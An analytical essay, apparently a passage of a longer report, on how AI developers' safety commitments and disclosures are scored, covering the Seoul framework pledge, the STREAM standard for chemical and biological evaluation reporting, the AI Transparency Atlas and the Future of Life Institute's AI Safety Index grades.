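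Some of the zeros on security come from how specific the wording was. Cohere stated that only employees who need cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role can use them. It got no credit for limiting access to model weights, because the scorers distinguished weights from cloud infrastructure. Google got that point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the published reason doesn't mention weights either. Meta, IBM and Stability AI also scored zero, but anyone could download the weights of their flagship models. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so it applies to these companies only before a release or for other models.

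It seems reasonable, then, to read the low scores on red-teaming reports and bounties as evidence of neglected promises, and the 23% on model weights as a finding about disclosure. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists each commitment beside what it has done, but note that this doesn't establish that the actions were sufficient.

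### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The next major set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was easier to check. The UK government announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that 16 companies had signed them, and the total later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies would define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached it, and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

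Stelling and colleagues count twelve signatories that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They name six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight companies without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, so its count presumably includes IBM and Samsung.

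This simple count still involves some judgement. Inflection published *Our policy on frontier safety* in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave the company several of its points based on that document. It predates the Seoul promise, and Stelling and colleagues evidently do not accept it as a framework that fulfils that promise.

There seems to be no newer count, so some of the eight may have published since. Changes are clearer among companies that already had a framework. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, and Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that December and revised its main policy in February 2026.

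Publication is a very weak test, since a vague framework passes as easily as a precise one, and Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework only 18% for content. Scoring companies on their promises also favours those that make none. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so they have broken no promise, while Mistral signed and is counted as having failed to keep its commitments.

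### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, in July 2025, shows why a scorer needs to record dates. Although xAI had promised to share evaluation results, its framework was still a draft at the time.

xAI eventually published the card, dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release. Unless the item specifies a deadline, a scorer would have been right to mark the report missing in late July and present in September. The White House commitment on public reporting, which xAI never signed, requires a report for every significant new release within its scope but sets no deadline. By contrast, the Transparency Index's item on risk evaluations requires publication at release.

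The six-week delay matters because people were already using the model. If the tests had revealed a serious danger, outsiders would have learned of it too late to object to the release. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds. A scorer who checked only whether the card existed would have given xAI the point by September and missed both the results and the change.

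## Scoring system cards: the STREAM standard and the AI Transparency Atlas

A system card can appear on time and still not give readers enough information to judge its tests. A score of 59% on a virology test could be reassuring or alarming, depending on what the questions were, whether safeguards blocked some of the answers and how well a trained virologist would have done. McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in August 2025 to specify what a card must contain for outsiders to interpret such a score. The AI Transparency Atlas, published in December 2025, covers many more models and topics in much less depth and uses language models to do the scoring.

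### What STREAM requires

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it from an earlier checklist by one of the team, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 items in six groups. To earn half a point on an item, a card must contain everything listed as the minimum. To earn a full point, it must also contain all or most of the detail listed for full credit.

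| Group | Items | One item from the group | Minimum (half a point) | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test can show | Whether a score could be strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent | The score ranges that would count, why, and whether the company set them in advance |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Answer key | Who wrote it | Any quality checks |
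| Elicitation | 3 | Methods used to draw out the model's ability | Prompts, tools and sampling, in brief | A detailed account, with limits on time or text |
| Model performance | 3 | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of test runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Conditions for human test-takers | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time actually spent |
| Interpretation | 5 | Time to consider results before release | Any statement about it | A rough figure, such as a number of days |

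At most 23 of the 28 items apply to any one test, because some items cover alternative test designs. Three items apply if people grade a test's open-ended answers, and three others apply if a language model does. Three items apply if the test has a human baseline, and two others apply if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so only 19 or 20 items apply to it.

McCaslin and colleagues consider every applicable item necessary, so if a card falls short of full credit on any of them, they do not consider its information sufficient for independent scrutiny. They do not weight the items, and they suggest charting the item scores so that readers can see a missing baseline even when the card describes its graders well.

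### What a reader needs in order to judge a score

A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, how they would do it and which of the model's abilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a small group with undergraduate science training and about $15,000, for whom laboratory technique is a major obstacle. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to that group, but much less so to a government programme that employs its own virologists.

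The card also needs to explain what readers can conclude from a given score. In the same example, the test is multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, and novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that ability.

Test construction matters because the format changes what a percentage means. On a question with five options and one correct answer, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any number of the five could be correct and the model must identify all of them, there are 31 possible answers, and a guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The number of questions matters too. If each question is an independent draw from a large pool of possible questions, the standard error of a score is

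SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions answered correctly and n is the number of questions. With a score of 60% on 33 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 17 percentage points in each direction. With 330 questions it extends about five.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or several attempts. In McCaslin and colleagues' illustrative figures, the same model averages 47% under standard conditions and 64% with extra supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little elicitation. Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a question may get no credit even if it knows the answer.

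A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's percentage score, but a poor baseline can mislead them. Experts who are badly paid or short of time may score poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The card therefore needs to describe the experts as well as their scores. If a card has no human baseline, STREAM requires it to explain why and provide another comparison.

Finally, the company has to connect the results to its conclusion and state what results would have changed that conclusion. Otherwise the company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores. For full credit, the card must also disclose whether the company registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

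### One result on four items

An invented example shows how little text some of the items require. Suppose that a system card contains this passage:

> With its safeguards switched off, the model answered 58% of our virology questions correctly (95% confidence interval 51–65%), below the expert average of 63%. We conclude that it does not cross our biological capability threshold.

In a second version, the company adds three sentences:

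> We used all 200 questions in the test and averaged the score over ten runs. Twelve virologists with doctorates took the same test. We would have treated the threshold as crossed at any score above 63%.

| Item | Short version | Longer version | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing |
| Who the human experts were | 0 | 0.5 | How the company recruited them |
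| What would have changed the conclusion | 0 | 0.5 | Whether the company registered this in advance |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 3 | |

The score rises from 0.5 to 3 out of 4, although the model, the test and the conclusion are the same. The added text shows that the confidence interval extends to 65%, so the model's true ability could lie above the company's own cutoff. STREAM gives the company credit for reporting the interval, but doesn't deduct points for drawing a conclusion that the test barely supports.

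### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The companies published these cards between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so the results can't show whether anyone tried to follow it. The cards were also among the most detailed then available, so other companies' cards would probably have done worse, and some flagship models had no card.

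All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two of them independently scored most of the tests, though only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini card. The three then settled disagreements together and sent their draft findings to the companies. They report no inter-rater agreement rate and acknowledge that other observers could reasonably disagree with some of the scores.

OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

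Reed and colleagues also took the highest score on each item across all the tests in the three cards. By this measure, developers fully met eight of 23 items and partly met another eight. The total is presumably 23 rather than 28 because no more than 23 items can apply to one test. This composite looks far better than any real card, but it shows that developers could fill many of the gaps by copying one another. For instance, Google's card gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, which the other two cards lacked, but left out the human scores that both included.

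None of the cards met the remaining seven items, which include a sample question with an answer, an adequate account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not state how results on several tests would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Reed and colleagues grant that a company may prefer to weigh its evidence as a whole, but suggest that it could still publish an indicative, non-binding set of worrying results.

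Their case studies show how such omissions can mislead. Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models showed modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because they took a harder version of the test, in which they had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to select only one.

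The o3 card has a related problem. OpenAI used the easier version of the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. On the harder version, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The easier version may therefore have failed to show real progress, perhaps because both models had reached its practical ceiling. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the results. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI could hardly have noted any departure from it.

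Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. A reader can't tell from the system card whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, or how detailed a good answer had to be. One sample question would have made this much clearer.

Reed and colleagues called for the same analysis of newer cards, but nobody seems to have published another STREAM analysis since. They had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed, so their scores may understate what developers report in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database of results from ordinary benchmarks, which held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026. According to its website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results omit at least one detail of the test setup, most often the limit on output length. Developers aren't responsible for all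 of these gaps, because the database draws partly on public leaderboards, but incomplete accounts of elicitation are clearly not limited to biology.

STREAM may also cover a shrinking part of the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues note that many benchmarks are approaching saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Developers increasingly supplement benchmarks with uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Researchers who run these studies told McCaslin and colleagues about compromises that readers would need to know, such as using a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one, or measuring over days what a real novice might learn over months. The first version of STREAM has no items for these compromises.

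### Before and after safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters around it. They can test the model without these safeguards, to find out what it is able to do, or with them, to find out what a user could get from it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that readers need both results, because the two combine into four quite different situations:

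| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks the dangerous ability** | Probably safe, even if anyone can download it | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Has the dangerous ability** | Possibly safe behind a restricted service, if nobody steals the weights | Unsafe to release without stronger safeguards |

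The March 2025 review mostly covers models released in 2024. OpenAI reported tests both with and without safeguards for o1. Google listed only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how low. Meta's disclosure on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no meaningful uplift, without specifying which version was tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test.

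Bowen and colleagues also ran an experiment on GPT-4o and o1. They had no access to the unprotected models, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely trigger refusals. Both models answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then gave the models 39 openly dangerous requests adapted from the same material. GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10–15%. The two models would seem equally risky if judged only on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. The sample is small (10–15% of 39 is about four to six requests), and the researchers present the results as an illustration rather than a safety assessment.

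One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, it hardly matters whether the released version refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals now shows whether the safeguards are likely to work on a later, more dangerous model. That is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to mark down the system card of a model that isn't dangerous.

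STREAM is more lenient. Developers must name the version tested and the safeguards in operation, but those that tested only one version can still earn full credit if they disclose this and explain why. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Testing without safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability, perhaps because the training that removes refusals can also damage performance.

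### The AI Transparency Atlas

Scoring one card with STREAM takes several people and much discussion. Mamirov and colleagues wanted a method that could cover hundreds of models. They began by examining documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names and evaluation information under 52, so a program can't find the relevant passage by searching for a standard heading. The researchers propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer would publish in a machine-readable format.

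The AI Transparency Atlas has its own list of eight weighted sections. The paper gives the total number of items as 23, but its table lists 36. The safety evaluation section has nine items, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), deception and hallucinations. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together form a single item worth 5% of the total score, less than the 6% for stating a model's inputs, outputs and token count.

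For each item, a program searches the public web and passes what it finds to three language models. Each model labels the information detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. According to the AI Transparency Atlas website, however, an item earns all its points if the information is present and none if it is absent. The published results are consistent with the website's rule. The 50 models lost a total of 148 points on the deception item, which is worth four points, so without partial credit 37 models scored zero on it. The losses on hallucinations and child safety also divide evenly by four, giving 31 and 29 models.

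This matters because Mamirov and colleagues argue that their method resists superficial compliance by giving vague statements less credit than substantive ones. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a vague statement earns either full credit or none, and neither the paper nor the website makes clear which applies when the language models label an item as merely mentioned.

Majority voting is also weaker protection against mistakes than it looks. If each of three scorers wrongly judges an item with probability e, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

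3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three language models make errors independently, a majority vote reduces an individual error rate of 20% to about 10%. But the three models read the same search results, so if the search misses a document, all three will probably make the same mistake and voting won't correct it. Mamirov and colleagues describe their method as validated because it ran on many types of model. They report no comparison with human scorers and no rate of agreement between the three language models. A comparison with human scorers would have been worthwhile, because the AI agent used for the 2025 Transparency Index missed some of what human searchers found.

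Large developers score higher. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach about 80%, while most providers fall below 60%. On the website, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each score 100% for safety evaluation. This means the program found something on each of the nine topics, but the score doesn't measure how well either model performed on them or whether the tests were sound.

xAI's high score in the Atlas is hard to reconcile with its very low score in the Transparency Index that same month. The two projects measure different things, and partly cover different models. The Atlas also draws on blog posts, and Mamirov and colleagues don't mention limiting these to the developer's own. But Grok 3 scores 100% on critical risk in the Atlas, so a brief mention is probably often enough to get credit.

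The scores for biological and chemical risk support this. The critical-risk section has items worth five, five, four, four and two points, so readers can often work out from a model's percentage which items it earned. At least six of the first eight models on the website must have received full credit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One of them is Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had listed no tests without safeguards. In the invented example above, the short passage and the longer one would presumably both earn all five points, even though the longer one earns six times as much credit on the four STREAM items.

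The Atlas is most useful for spotting topics that developers neglect. If a cheap search finds nothing on deception for 37 of 50 models, the topic is worth a closer look, although the search may have missed some disclosures. A high score is mainly useful for identifying documents worth scoring with a more detailed checklist.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

A card can describe a test thoroughly but omit the circumstances in which it was run. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving 0 for no reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. Like McCaslin and colleagues, they judged only the reporting, so an evaluator with no review process could earn full marks by disclosing and justifying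 the lack of one.

The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored much lower on the evaluators' access to the model and other resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the company selected the evaluators, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, and it was mostly about the people who provided human baselines rather than the evaluators. All three came from developers, while the seven reports by outside organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero on integrity.

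These evaluators may still have been independent. Ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a small field where people judge evaluators informally, by their work and reputation, and companies grant access voluntarily. But a reader outside that field can't tell whether an evaluator had two days or two months, or whether it depends on the company for its next contract. STREAM covers part of this with items on graders' affiliations and the time available before release, but it has none on how the company chose or paid an outside evaluator.

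No report in the sample stated when its findings would no longer apply, for instance after the developer trained the model further. This is surprising because developers often keep changing a model and the software around it after testing.

### When detail could help an attacker

Developers have a good reason to leave some details out of their system cards. A sample question about enhancing a pathogen could teach a reader something dangerous, and even naming the pathogen could draw attention to it. A full account of elicitation could help someone bypass a model's safeguards. A checklist that gives zero for anything missing would penalise developers for being careful.

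STREAM lets developers black out major parts of the sample question it requires, as long as the rest still conveys how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' example hides the pathogen, the genetic target and the steps, but shows that the answer has to include a detailed protocol. OpenAI published redacted test material in 2024, so redaction is evidently practical. Developers may also worry that a published question will end up in training data and spoil the test, but Reed and colleagues reply that a single question poses little risk.

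Where redaction isn't enough, the developer can give the information to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer then loses no credit if the card confirms this and includes the third party's statement about the material it saw. The Transparency Index makes no such allowance. Bowen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a government institute receives the full methods and results and writes a public summary. They also think a company should at least disclose whether a model crossed each capability threshold.

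The argument that disclosure is dangerous applies to only a small part of the checklist. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, a confidence interval or how many days the safety team had to study the results. Among the items that all three cards in Reed and colleagues' study failed, sample questions and elicitation details raise plausible security concerns. Disclosing which results would have changed a company's conclusion mostly doesn't, because the company can state a cutoff score without describing the questions. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers withhold proprietary methods, which protects a commercial interest rather than public safety, and let them decide much of what counts as sensitive.

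When an item is scored on an attestation, the score also shows that someone trustworthy has seen the information, rather than that the public can check it. This is a sensible compromise for dangerous material, but it works only if readers have reason to trust the third party, which depends on its independence, its access to the model and the time it had. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely disclose these details, so a card that relies on an attestation should include them.

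## The AI Safety Index: expert grades based on a list of indicators

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index have much more freedom than scorers who use STREAM or the Transparency Index, who follow a written rule for each point. The reviewers read evidence on a fixed list of indicators, decide for themselves which indicators matter most, and give each company a letter grade in each of six broad domains. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition since November 2024 and seems to be the latest.

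### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. They used system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not cover the incidents that AI companies reported later that summer.

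The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with an entry for each company on each indicator. The sheets also summarised relevant Chinese, European and US state rules, but only as background. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. They were asked to apply absolute standards rather than rank the companies against each other. The experts graded the domains they knew best, so some domains had fewer than seven graders.

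Each domain has its own grading scale. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means the assessments are partial, there is little outside input, and serious harms are "mostly controlled". An F means the company has no credible assessment. Each grade combines several conditions, and a company can easily meet the standard for a B on one and a D on another, so the reviewer has to decide which condition should count for more.

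The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0, 3.7, 3.3 and so on to 0 for an F. It then takes two averages:

D = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

S = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6

D is a company's score in one domain, gᵢ is the grade from reviewer i, n is the number of reviewers who graded that domain, and S is the overall score. The six domains count equally, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would count for about 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator for about 1.7%. But reviewers can weight indicators unequally, and nobody outside knows what weights they used. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes grades "across 37 indicators", but reviewers don't grade indicators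 individually.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
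| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The current harms domain includes benchmark results, safety incidents, privacy and military use. The existential safety domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It is the industry's weakest domain, and reviewers judged the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate".

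The largest gap between neighbours is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart.

### What the letters hide

The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave OpenAI a C+ with a score of 2.31. Seven months later OpenAI had a C with 2.28. The scores differ by only 0.03, but they fall on either side of 2.3, the value of a C+.

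| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
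| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

All 24 scores in the table are consistent with rounding down, so that a company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. The Future of Life Institute doesn't state this rule, and the text of its Summer 2026 report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, while the scorecard shows a C. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, OpenAI would have received a C+ both times. Anthropic's 2.66 would also have been a B-, so the widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ depends on the rounding.

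The scorecard marks OpenAI with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but they have no arrows because neither crossed a grade boundary.

An overall score can also stay steady while the grades behind it change more. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, and its grades for governance and information sharing each fell by one step. Its grades for existential safety and current harms each rose by one step. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, as the institute reports, but with a lower grade than it had in 2025.

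Some of these score changes may come from the change in reviewers. Two of the eight experts on the Winter 2025 panel left and one new expert joined. If everyone graded every domain, the two who left had graded half a point above the rest, and the newcomer grades like the rest, the change of panel alone would lower every score by 0.125. That is four times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and most companies had released newer models.

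DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud went from D to F in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute had advised both in December to establish "basic model evaluations", so they presumably had few evaluations to report then either. Stricter grading seems a likelier cause of the two drops than worse practice. It may also help explain why DeepSeek's overall score rose by 0.65 points in one edition and fell by 0.55 in the next.

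### Disagreement between reviewers

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their range, the number of reviewers for each domain or any measure of agreement. An average of 2.0 could come from five reviewers who all gave a C, or from five who gave two Bs, a C and two Ds.

Reviewers sometimes disagreed in their comments. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how to treat missing evidence, and that decision matters a great deal for companies that publish little.

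An invented figure gives a sense of how precise the scores could be. The standard error of a domain score is

SE = σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' grades. With five reviewers and a σ of 0.7, or about two steps on the scale, the standard error is 0.31, which is about one step. Averaging over six domains would reduce it to 0.13 if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a reviewer who is strict in one domain is likely to be strict in the others. However, strictness mostly cancels out in comparisons between companies that the same people graded. The ranking within one edition is therefore more reliable than the level of the grades or their change over time, and the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta probably reflects a real difference.

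Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies. The institute could still publish the spread of grades for each company and domain without revealing who gave them.

### One indicator, from evidence to grade

One indicator in the risk assessment domain covers uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help. According to its entries, Anthropic had run two controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, the model under review. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. Google mentioned none in its system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though an outside laboratory had run a trial that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for each of the other six companies is "Not Mentioned".

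Nobody turns these entries into a score. Each reviewer reads them together with five other indicators and picks one letter grade for the whole domain. One reviewer might give Anthropic credit for testing the previous model, and another might not. Google's case is even less clear, because the Future of Life Institute's entry on dangerous capabilities lists preliminary results from the same laboratory's trial among the evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader can't reproduce a company's grade from the evidence, or tell how much the lack of uplift trials lowered it.

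The experts' grades can be compared with a mechanical score based on the same evidence. In the table below, a company gets one point for each of the six indicators on which the institute found any relevant practice for the model under review. A bug bounty programme counts only if it covers the model's behaviour, including attempts to extract its training data.

| Company | Indicators with a point | Points out of 6 | Experts' grade |
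|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Capability evaluations, elicitation, external testing, bug bounty | 4 | C+ |
| Meta | The same four | 4 | D+ |
| xAI | Capability evaluations, elicitation | 2 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None | 0 | F |

The two methods broadly agree on the order. No company earns a point for uplift trials or for independent review of its evaluations, so the differences in points all come from the other four indicators. But the experts put Meta a full letter grade below the three leaders, whereas the binary rule doesn't distinguish them. The experts may well be right, since a binary rule ignores the quality of the tests. The report's explanation doesn't settle this, because it mentions that Meta omitted evaluations of manipulation, but the evidence shows none for OpenAI either.

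Expert reviewers can also give credit that a strict reading of the criteria would not allow. The safety frameworks domain is supposed to assess published frameworks, and neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has one. Reviewers still gave each a D-, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Mechanical scoring would have given both zero, and anyone could have checked the result.

Expert grading is better than a fixed checklist for weighing a policy against a company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for its child-safety partnerships regardless of anything else the company did. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

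### Does the method suit open models?

Mistral came last in its first appearance and objected that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops its open models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his team had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered the survey. This explains why some evidence may be missing, but it doesn't settle whether the criteria are fair to open models. EleutherAI made a similar complaint about the Transparency Index.

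One indicator clearly counts against open models because it covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). Such removal is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. Another indicator, whether customers can run a powerful model privately, favours open models. The list includes no obvious credit for the outside scrutiny that open weights allow after release.

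The fine-tuning indicator is too small to explain Mistral's position. It is one of nine in its domain, so with equal weighting it counts for 1/54 of the total. Raising Mistral's grade on it from an F to an A+ would add only 0.08 points, leaving the company at 0.41, still behind DeepSeek. Most of what reviewers found missing, such as a published safety framework, doesn't depend on how a company releases its models. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its leading model, yet it finished ahead of xAI, which doesn't.

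Mistral has a stronger objection to its score on one benchmark, Stanford's HELM Safety. Its model had the lowest average on each of the four benchmarks used in the index, but its HELM Safety average of 0.67 includes a 0.14 on a three-option test of social bias. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves out its score of 0.00 on the same test. Both scores are well below what guessing would produce, so they probably reflect the format of the answers rather than bias. Without the test, Mistral's average would be about 0.8, level with DeepSeek and Z.ai. It would still be last on the other three benchmarks, and by a wide margin on AIR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. Mistral scored 0.40 there. Z.ai's open model scored 0.94, the highest of any company, so open weights don't prevent a good result.

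### Survey answers and the institute's own views

Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. The five companies that answered in Winter 2025 also took the top five places. xAI then stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta began answering and rose from sixth to fourth.

Answering the survey earns some credit in itself, because it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If the indicators are weighted equally, moving from F to A on this one adds about 0.07 points. That is more than the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, but far less than xAI's fall of 0.52. The loss of evidence may have mattered more, since xAI's largest falls were in governance and information sharing, where companies' own answers are especially useful. Other things changed too. Meta, for example, published a much fuller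 safety report.

Answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and the index criticises it for this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't specify their timing and received no such criticism.

Another objection is that the Future of Life Institute has strong views. It calls the index "impartial" but also says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could have good safety practices and still reject that policy.

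The Future of Life Institute's main defence is that independent experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, assign the grades. It also publishes the evidence so that companies can challenge it. But the institute's staff choose the indicators and write the grading sheets, where they sometimes include their own judgements. In the 2026 edition, they wrote in the entry on Google's bug bounty that the company "has vaguely promised" to respond promptly. In the previous edition, they wrote that the safeguards in Anthropic's framework lacked "actionable and measurable protocols". Some of the experts also campaign on AI. Sneha Revanur founded a group that advocates regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

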